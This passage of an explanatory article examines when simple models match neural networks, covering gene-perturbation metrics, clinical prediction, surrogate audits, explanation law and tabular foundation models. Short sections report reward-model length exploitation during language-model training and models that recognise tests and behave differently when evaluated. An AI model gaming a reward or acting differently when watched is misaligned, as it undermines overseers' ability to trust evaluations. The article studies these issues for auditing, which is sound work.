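The second model has the larger error even though it found every real effect, because its small mistakes on many unaffected genes add up to more than the effects themselves. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that unaffected genes also dilute the signal during training, which pushes models towards average predictions. Giving more weight to the genes that change improved the models. The dilution could explain why several of the networks tested by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave nearly constant outputs.

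Miller and colleagues tested whether each metric scored a prediction made from real cells with the same perturbation (the positive control) much better than an uninformative average (the negative control). Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, squared error often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics consistently passed. Deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model on the metrics that passed, but they beat the additive formula only in some cases.

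The reply is therefore stronger against the second test than the first. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also repeated their first test, once using only the genes that changed most and once using the correlation between predicted and observed changes, and the additive formula still did best. Miller and colleagues consider that correlation poorly calibrated too. According to slides from EMBL (2025), perturbed cells differ systematically from untreated ones, which inflates the correlation, so even a model that always predicts the average change can score well.

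Weighted metrics only slightly penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same, because each gene's weight depends on how much it really changed, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. That may be acceptable when looking for a drug target's main effects, but not when checking for side effects.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) considers the dispute unresolved and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that a simple method beat deep models on four datasets, but on a different task, predicting how a new group of cells would respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups.

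### Clinical prediction

Medical researchers have long used logistic regression to predict outcomes such as death from a table of patient data, and many have tried to improve on it with machine learning. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the two. According to *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, they found no conclusive evidence that machine learning was better, and many problems with the studies' quality. A separate review of models for five-year breast cancer survival found a negligible improvement from machine learning.

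*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reports a similar result for models that predict which stroke patients won't benefit from having a clot removed. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, ranging from 0.78 to 0.87, while machine-learning models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. The averages come from different studies, so the difference between them is weak evidence that regression predicts better. The review attributes the wide range for machine learning partly to small samples and overfitting, which would make some of the highest scores as unreliable as the lowest.

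*Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* (2026) compared methods on the same group of adults receiving treatment for HIV. Logistic regression ranked the patients slightly better than the other main models did. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) argues that neither logistic regression nor machine learning is best in general, because their performance depends on the number of patients and predictors, the quality of the data and how linear the relationships are. It adds that machine learning is clearly better for medical images and text.

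These studies, too, compare only accuracy. Suppose two unrelated blood tests are equally informative about a disease. A model that uses only the first test has the same AUC as a model that uses only the second, but the two models could rank the same patient very differently. Equal AUCs in a medical review therefore can't show that the machine-learning models learned something close to a logistic regression.

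### Answer length in reward models

Developers of language models often train a second network, a *reward model*, to estimate how much people would like an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) compared these scores with answer length and found very strong correlations. This is direct evidence of what the reward models had learned, because the scores are their own outputs.

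If a reward model's scores correlate with answer length, they may depend on length itself or on useful detail, which longer answers tend to contain. One could separate these explanations by adding empty sentences to an answer and checking whether its score rises, or by comparing answers of equal length.

Singhal and colleagues also found that length dominated when a language model was trained on the scores, which suggests that making answers longer was an easy way to raise the score. They tried changing the preference data, the reward model's training and the language model's training, but nothing worked in every setting. The changes generally brought answers closer to their original length, sometimes without making them worse. These results are for reward models from 2023. Newer ones may depend less on length, which can be checked by running them on a few thousand answers.

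### Telling the causes of a match apart

A simple model may match a complex one because the data contain little signal. This is the most likely explanation for the criminal risk scores. COMPAS and the regressions on two, five and seven features all scored between about 65% and 68% on the Broward data. Singh and Castillo found a similar match in Catalonia, where their short scoring rules were right for 64.6% of people and a large collection of decision trees was right for 63.6%. But the signal may be weak only in the inputs that both models received. Better inputs could reveal a difference between the models, so the comparison is worth repeating when new data become available.

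A poor metric can also make models appear to match, or even rank a worse model above a better one. In the same test, the risk score that Catalan prisons currently use was right for 71.5% of people, more than either of the new models. Its accuracy was high because it rarely predicted that anyone would return to prison, and it missed 84% of those who did. Balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, was 55% for the current score and about 70% for both new models. Scoring a constant prediction too would expose this problem, and a positive control like the one Miller and colleagues used shows how much better a good model could score.

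In other cases, people have already done the difficult work of choosing and summarizing the inputs. The number of previous convictions summarizes a long record, and the choice of which substances to measure in a laboratory test reflects decades of research. A network given such inputs may have little left to learn. Machine learning's clear advantage on medical images and text fits this explanation, though images also contain far more information than a short table. One could test the explanation by giving the network the original records and checking whether it outperforms a simple model that uses the summaries.

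Finally, the network may have learned a simple function. Comparing outputs can establish this, but comparing accuracy cannot. The aftershock network's forecasts, for example, followed a single measure of stress. The gene models show why both kinds of comparison are useful. Their outputs showed that several of them hardly responded to the choice of genes, whereas their errors alone might have suggested that they were poor approximations to the additive formula.

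## What can an auditor conclude from a finding of simplicity?

Suppose a lender decides on loans with a network that takes 30 inputs, and an auditor finds that a weighted sum of three of them reproduces nearly all its decisions. (The lender and its numbers are invented.) The surrogate is

score = 0.05 × income − 0.06 × debt + 0.8 × area − 0.5

Income is in thousands of dollars a year. Debt is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments. Area is the past repayment rate in the applicant's postcode, measured in standard deviations from the average. The network approves a loan when its logit is above 0, and the surrogate approves when the score is above 0.

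### Predictions and proxies

The formula summarizes what drives most of the decisions, and the auditor can check its predictions. Take an applicant with an income of 40, debt of 35 and an area value of −0.5. The score is 2.0 − 2.1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.0, which means a refusal. If the formula is right, the network would approve the same application with an income above 60, debt below about 18 or an area value above 0.75. The auditor can test this by changing one input at a time and running the network again.

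If the network's decisions on a few hundred applicants flip near the predicted values, that is better evidence for the surrogate than high fidelity on ordinary applications. Changing a single input breaks the correlations that can let a surrogate succeed with the wrong features, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanation of a bail classifier. These predictions concern only the network's output, not whether someone with a higher income would repay.

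The formula can also help an auditor find proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected trait such as race. This is possible even if the network doesn't receive race, as long as the auditor knows it from another source for a sample of applicants. With a linear surrogate, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each input's weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that input.

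| Input | Average, group A | Average, group B | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62 | 54 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Debt | 30 | 31 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Area | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The surrogate's gap between groups is 1.10, and 58% of it comes from the postcode. That is a good lead, but the auditor still has to confirm it on the network, for example by swapping area values between applicants. The network's gap may also differ from 1.10, because the errors of a least-squares surrogate average zero over everybody it was fitted to, but not necessarily within each group.

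A simple function can be unfair or wrong. "Refuse everyone from these ten postcodes" is simpler than the formula above, and a network that has learned a shortcut will also have a short, faithful surrogate. The auditor also needs repayment records to check whether the rule predicts repayment, and whether area still helps to predict it within each group.

### What random queries can miss

If the surrogate and the network disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

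p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 queries and no disagreements, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. A few disagreements raise the limit:

| Disagreements in 3,000 queries | Observed rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

A limit of 0.1% still allows up to 10,000 disagreements a day in a system used ten million times a day. A behaviour that occurs on one input in a million would appear about ten times a day in that system, but a test of 3,000 queries has only a 0.3% chance of triggering it. An auditor would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running that many is easy with a small network but expensive with a large language model, where somebody would also have to notice the behaviour among three million answers.

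The limit holds only if the auditor chose the surrogate before drawing the test inputs. If the auditor tries 100 surrogates on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one that never disagrees, the limit rises to about 0.25%, because any of the 100 could have passed by luck. The inputs must also be independent. Three thousand requests from 30 users provide much less evidence about other users than one request from each of 3,000 users.

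Small groups need their own samples. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of its members. Finding no disagreements among those 60 shows only that the group's disagreement rate is probably below about 5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,000 applications from the group, again with no disagreements.

### Average case and worst case

All these limits hold only for the reference distribution. Suppose the network and the surrogate disagree only on self-employed applicants with no credit history, who make up 0.05% of the test inputs. If the lender starts advertising to them and they become 5% of applicants, the disagreement rate rises a hundredfold, although neither model has changed.

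An auditor can allow for a shift in the inputs by assuming a limit on its size. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the disagreement rate can't become more than c times as high. With c = 10, an upper bound of 0.1% on the disagreement rate becomes 1%. This bound doesn't cover inputs that could never have appeared in the test.

The most extreme shift in inputs happens when an attacker chooses them. An attacker who finds a one-in-a-million input on which the network and the simpler function disagree can send it every time, so the auditor needs to know the worst-case disagreement rather than the average.

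An auditor can compare a network with its simpler surrogate on every possible input if there are few enough. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have only 1,048,576 combinations, but 40 have about a trillion. For larger input spaces, the auditor can search for disagreements by starting from ordinary inputs and changing them step by step to move the two models' outputs further apart. A large disagreement shows that the surrogate fails on that input. If the search finds none, a better search might still succeed. For small ReLU networks, software can sometimes prove a limit on the disagreement over a whole region of inputs, because the difference between such a network and a linear surrogate is piecewise linear.

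### Models that recognise a test

A network that scores loan applications from a table can behave differently in a test only if the test rows differ from real ones. A language model's input can contain many more signs of a test. It may include an implausible story or a conspicuous temptation to misbehave, and the model may act differently because of them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It also reports that developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but an auditor can't assume that test results carry over to ordinary use.

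If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, three million test prompts will give the same clean result as 3,000. Auditors can learn more by comparing the surrogate's fidelity on inputs from logs of real use with its fidelity on the test prompts. People can also deliberately build models with hidden behaviour that such checks miss.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) distinguishes between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Most tests of simplicity belong to the first stage, but a surrogate can also help with the second. The lender could run the formula alongside the network on every application and send the largest disagreements to a person. The one-in-a-million case that a sample of 3,000 misses will then come up for review when it happens, if the two models disagree on it.

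### What each level of access allows

Some auditors have only a table of past cases, like Tan and colleagues with their four risk scores, and can't run the model on new inputs. Those who can run it may have any of four levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure agreement on decisions and test changed inputs | Can't see how close a decision was |
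| Outputs with probabilities | Measure linearity, interactions and effective degree | Can't see how the network reaches its output |
| Internal activations | Train probes and, if able to alter activations, test which parts the network needs | Covers only the inputs the auditor runs |
| Full weights and training data | Compute slopes, prove some facts about all inputs, train new copies | Proofs are rarely feasible for large networks |

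Auditing is much easier when the auditor can see the model's probabilities as well as its decisions. With decisions alone, the auditor can take an approved and a refused application and repeatedly halve the interval between them, keeping the half in which the decision changes. Twenty queries locate a point of change to within a millionth of the original distance. The auditor has to repeat this in many directions to map the boundary, and still learns nothing about the probabilities on either side. If the auditor can see probabilities and the logit is linear in the 30 inputs, 31 well-chosen queries determine every constant in the formula, and a few hundred more can check it.

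To learn whether the network uses the information a probe finds, the auditor must be able to change the activations as well as read them.

An auditor who has the weights can sometimes draw a conclusion about every possible case. In a plain stack of layers, if all the first-layer weights on an input variable are zero, the output cannot depend on that variable. An auditor without the weights could change the variable in 3,000 random applications and see no effect, but that would only show that such a change matters in less than about 0.1% of cases.

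An auditor who queries a company's server has to trust that customers get the same model. An auditor with the weights can compare them with those in use. The training data can show why the function is simple, for instance because an easy cue predicted the label in almost every example. The auditor can also use the data to retrain the same architecture and check whether the same simple function comes back.

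### What to report

A claim such as "the network is 99.7% explained by three inputs" is of little use without the details of the test. The table lists what an audit report should contain, with entries for the invented lender.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Version in use on 1 March; decisions, probabilities and a description of the architecture |
| Inputs used | 3,000 random applications from February, separate from those used to fit the surrogate |
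| Tolerance | Same decision, set before the test |
| Fidelity overall | 2,991 of 3,000 (99.7%); disagreement rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence |
| Fidelity by subgroup | Under 25: 144 of 150 (96%); 25 and over: 2,847 of 2,850 (99.9%) |
| Largest disagreements | All nine cases in full; six are applicants under 25 with no credit history |
| Constant baseline | Always approving agrees with the network on 80% |
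| Untrained baseline | The best three-input formula agrees with an untrained copy of the network on 69% |

The surrogate disagrees with the network nearly 40 times as often on younger applicants as on older ones, a problem the overall figure doesn't show. Because the sample includes only 150 younger applicants, their true disagreement rate could be as high as 8%. The list of disagreements suggests a reason, which the auditor can test by sampling more applicants with no credit history.

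If the lender also sets interest rates from the network's probabilities, the report needs a second tolerance for the probabilities, such as a difference of at most two percentage points.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy shows whether the simplicity came from training. Here it did, since a network with random weights depends on many more than three inputs. The comparison might come out differently for a claim of linearity. If a linear formula with all 30 inputs matched the untrained copy almost as well as it matched the trained network, the good match would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

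### The right to an explanation in the EU

The person who was refused a loan may also want to know why. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right under the EU's AI Act to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses the AI system. These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

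It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

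Article 86 depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and those rules have been postponed, although the article itself has not. The amended Act also exempts operators of most high-risk systems in service before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. (Public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A lender that refuses a loan today could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't yet bind it.

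The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian court had found that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given a customer this information, and another court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to do in practice. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025 that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

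SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any discrepancy between the actual profiling result and the one it had given the customer.

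The case did not concern surrogates, but the words "actually applied" make it risky to offer one as the whole explanation. If the surrogate relied on different features from the network, the lender would be describing a procedure it never followed. And if the two models disagreed on 0.3% of applicants, about 3,000 in every million would receive an explanation of the wrong result.

A surrogate is much better suited to finding out what would have changed the decision. The formula suggests that the applicant with a score of −1.0 needed an income above 60. The lender can run the network with that income and report the result, which is true of the network even if the surrogate is poor elsewhere. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

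### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. They needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough.

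The comments accept several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Applied to the surrogate, with invented averages for those who just passed, it works like this:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
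|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Debt | −2.1 | −1.8 | 0.3 |
| Area | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The first reason would be income and the second would be debt. This method only works if each factor has its own points, as it always does in an additive model. In a network with strong interactions, there are several ways to divide the points among the factors, and they may put different reasons first. Finding that a network is nearly additive therefore helps a lender that has to explain refusals.

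The surrogate's factors must still be the ones the network used. If the network relies on savings, and the surrogate includes income only because it is correlated with savings, then "income" is not an accurate reason. The CFPB circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) notes that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. It also cites Regulation B's appendix, under which lenders can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the one they used.

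In May 2025, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew that circular and a later one on the same subject. The CFPB gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden of compliance, and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The Act, the regulation and the official comments still require accurate reasons, but the CFPB's explicit warning about approximations is gone. A lender that uses a surrogate would still be wise to test it, for example by setting each stated factor to a passing value in the network and checking that the logit rises as expected.

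The legal consequences of finding a proxy have also changed. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the amendments remove every reference to disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation. If an auditor finds that 58% of a gap between groups comes from the postcode, that finding may therefore matter less under Regulation B than it did a year earlier. It could still matter under other laws or as evidence of intentional discrimination.

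### Guidance for American banks

American banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced the guidance in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It acknowledges that evaluating a model's theory isn't always practical, and lists interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models as alternatives. A surrogate is an interpretability measure, and a simple model trained on the true outcomes would be a benchmark.

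The guidance treats comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as a separate part of validation, so a faithful surrogate would not be enough for a thorough review. A surrogate may be especially useful for models that a bank buys, because the bank can fit one from inputs and outputs alone, even if the seller withholds the code and data. The guidance still recommends that the bank understand the design and performance of these models.

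The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG's *Model risk management*, the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including those two kinds.

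## When should a simple model replace the network?

If a simple model can do a network's job, an organisation could make its decisions with the simple model instead. The organisation could then give exact reasons for each decision, because people could read the calculation that produced it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this should be normal practice wherever a decision can do serious harm, as in bail, parole and medicine.

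### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which cases those are.

Opaque models are also harder to use correctly. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not know this. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. Rudin calculates that if COMPAS uses over 130 factors and staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain a mistake. With only the 26 questionnaire items behind the general risk score, about 23% of forms would contain one at the same error rate.

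Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and build better inputs, which improved the predictions significantly.

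Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to decide what counts as equally accurate.

One reply is that good simple models are expensive to build, as Rudin acknowledges. Someone who knows the field has to construct the inputs, and an algorithm then has to find the model that minimises

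share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

where size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The problem is computationally hard in general, though one program found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. That list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. This is less persuasive for a small organisation with no specialists, or for decisions that do little harm when they are wrong.

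Another reply is that a simple model can match a network on average but do worse on hard cases, such as patients with an unusual combination of illnesses. Only a test on those cases can show whether it does.

For images and text, no readable model of the raw input comes close to a network's performance. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that networks dominate on such data and attributes this to a lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two people with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend. Rudin claims that complex networks have made no difference to many noisy problems "because they can't", and bases this on a theory about how many good models a dataset allows.

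### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as every model f in a chosen class for which

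L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong in 28% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 29%.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give an example from lending. They trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults from 23 inputs:

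| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Each accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so the exact order means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy. But the models used the inputs differently. Shuffling one input, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

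Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist when the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, is large. Suppose a complex class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, and a random sample of 526 are the simple ones. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%.

Real simple models aren't a random sample, so the paper also proves a version with a different assumption. Suppose every model in the set has a simple model within distance δ, and small changes to a model change its error only slightly. Then the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it, and a larger set has room for more balls.

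This proof relies heavily on the assumption about distance. If the best complex model has a simple model close to it, that simple model is nearly as accurate, even if the set of good models is tiny. The set's size matters more when only some good models have a simple model nearby, because a larger set is then more likely to include one of them.

To test the idea, Semenova and colleagues sampled decision trees up to seven questions deep on 38 datasets and estimated what fraction had an error within five points of the best. The largest fractions were about 10⁻³⁹. At that size, the random-sample argument would require about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models, so it can't explain why simple models do well on these datasets.

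On the datasets with the largest fractions, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to random forests came within about five points of one another. They also performed similarly on some datasets with small fractions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that if several kinds of algorithm perform similarly, a simple model may exist. Five points is a loose standard, though, and if logistic regression does well, you already have a simple model.

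### Why noise enlarges the set

Suppose each label is flipped with probability ρ. A model with error e on the clean labels then has error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e on the noisy ones, so the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a gap of four points becomes two, and more models fall within a fixed margin of the best.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how noise makes training error a less reliable guide to error on new data, so complex models overfit more. Analysts who check their models on held-out data respond by choosing a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best. When the team flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good four-level decision trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets of good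 models rests mostly on experiments.

Sometimes no simple model performs nearly as well as the best one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared many models of California house prices, and all 16 whose squared error was within 15% of the best were boosted trees.

Software can list every small decision tree that predicts nearly as well as the best one (the Rashomon set), so an analyst can choose among them for other reasons, such as a risk estimate that never falls as debt rises. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, recover almost all of the set with far less time and memory than earlier methods. Computing the exact set is generally intractable for neural networks, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), so researchers study only the networks that their own training runs produce.

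### The accuracy gap on tables in 2026

Results from *tabular foundation models* contradict Rudin's claim that complex networks can't help with noisy tables. These models are transformers pretrained on large collections of artificial tables. An analyst gives the model the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it makes predictions without further training.

The best-known family is TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets with 748 to 150,000 rows each (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). The best version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the strongest model of any other kind on 96% of test splits. The standard version has an Elo rating of 1,866, compared with 1,404 for a tuned combination of LightGBM boosted trees, which implies an expected win rate of about 93%. These comparisons count a narrow win as much as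 a large one.

Other studies measure the gap. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets and XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, averaged 0.828, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage over boosted trees at two to four points of accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, also a boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Rudin and colleagues expected complex models to have no advantage on this problem.

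The advantage can disappear on larger tables. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3 with half its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.789 |
| eICU | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.760 |

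A transformer with half the layers scores nearly as well, which is another case of unused depth. But a 12-layer transformer is no easier to understand than a 24-layer one.

Boosted trees aren't readable either, so most of these results don't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests this for heart disease. An additive model scored 0.8430, the foundation model TabICL 0.8440 and CatBoost 0.8439. These differences are below 0.005, the threshold set in advance for treating a difference as unimportant. The additive model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, so models with nearly equal scores had again learned different functions. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to produce predictions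 for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

On other datasets, the gap between the network and the simple model is larger, or the simple model does better. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a version of TabPFN had an AUC of 0.885 on a breast cancer dataset, compared with 0.852 for logistic regression. On the newton_hema dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.952 for TabPFN.

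In late 2026, the best networks are typically two or three points ahead of boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. Their lead over the best readable models is less certain, because Prior Labs' TabArena tables include no linear or additive model.

A better network can also move a simple model outside the Rashomon set. Suppose the margin is one point and a foundation model lowers the best error from 28% to 26%. A formula with an error of 28.5% was in the set before and is now outside it. A claim that a simple model is as good as any other therefore needs a recent comparison. TabPFN-3.5 now makes this easy, taking about two seconds per thousand training rows.

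### Ways to use a simple model

An organisation can train a simple model in place of the network, use the network to help build one, or run the two side by side.

| Approach | When it is better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the simple model to the true labels | Many reliable labels and meaningful inputs | May miss patterns when labels are few |
| Fit it to the network's outputs | Few labels but many unlabelled cases | Copies the network's mistakes |
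| Use the network only to find features | Images, text or other raw data | The features may be unreadable |
| Keep the network and use the simple model as a check | The network is clearly more accurate | Errors that both models make go unnoticed |

Fitting a simple model directly to the labels should usually come before trying to copy the network with one. Rudin and colleagues point out that a simpler copy of a fixed, complicated function will generally be imperfect, while a simple model fitted to noisy labels need not be less accurate than a complicated one, because no model can predict the noise. They recommend measuring how accurate opaque models are, then trying to match that accuracy with modern interpretable methods. They would start with an additive model that uses few inputs and add pairwise interactions if the data require more complexity.

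Fitting a simple model to the network's outputs makes more sense when labels are scarce, as in Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data. The simple model still has to be tested against true labels.

A simple model can use features from any complex model. Rudin and colleagues describe a method that takes the thresholds from boosted trees and searches for a single accurate tree that uses only those thresholds. Similarly, a network might measure a tumour's width on a scan, and a short formula might turn that width into a risk. A doctor can check the width with a ruler. If the formula instead uses 50 unnamed activations, nobody can check what it means, even though it is short.

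### A worked comparison

Suppose a hospital has a network that predicts which patients will return within 30 days, and a simple model fitted to the same records. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.) On 10,000 test cases, only the network is right in 300 and only the simple model is right in 260. In all other cases both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. The network's lead is

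(300 − 260) / 10,000 = 0.4 percentage points

and its standard error is

√(300 + 260 − 40²/10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.24 percentage points

The 95% interval is 0.4 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.1 to 0.9. What the hospital should do depends on how much accuracy it is willing to lose:

| Largest acceptable loss | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1 point | Replace the network, because the whole interval is below the limit |
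| 0.5 points | Collect more cases, because the interval extends beyond the limit |
| None | Keep the network, which is probably slightly better |

If the lead stayed at 0.4 points, showing that the loss is below 0.5 points would take about 215,000 test cases. The hospital should choose its limit before the test, as the heart disease study did, or it may be tempted to choose one that gives the answer it wants.

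The models may differ in accuracy even if the interval includes zero. With 1,000 cases and the same rates, the interval would run from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so a loss of nearly two points would be plausible.

The limit on lost accuracy should depend on how much harm the errors do. A network that is 0.4 percentage points more accurate makes 40 fewer errors per 10,000 patients. A readable model may be worth those extra errors if most of them are needless follow-up calls, but it may not be if they are missed emergencies.

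Suppose the hospital then separates out patients on dialysis:

| Patients | Cases | Only network right | Only simple model right | Network's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 1,000 | 80 | 30 | 5.0 (3.0 to 7.0) |
| All others | 9,000 | 220 | 230 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) |

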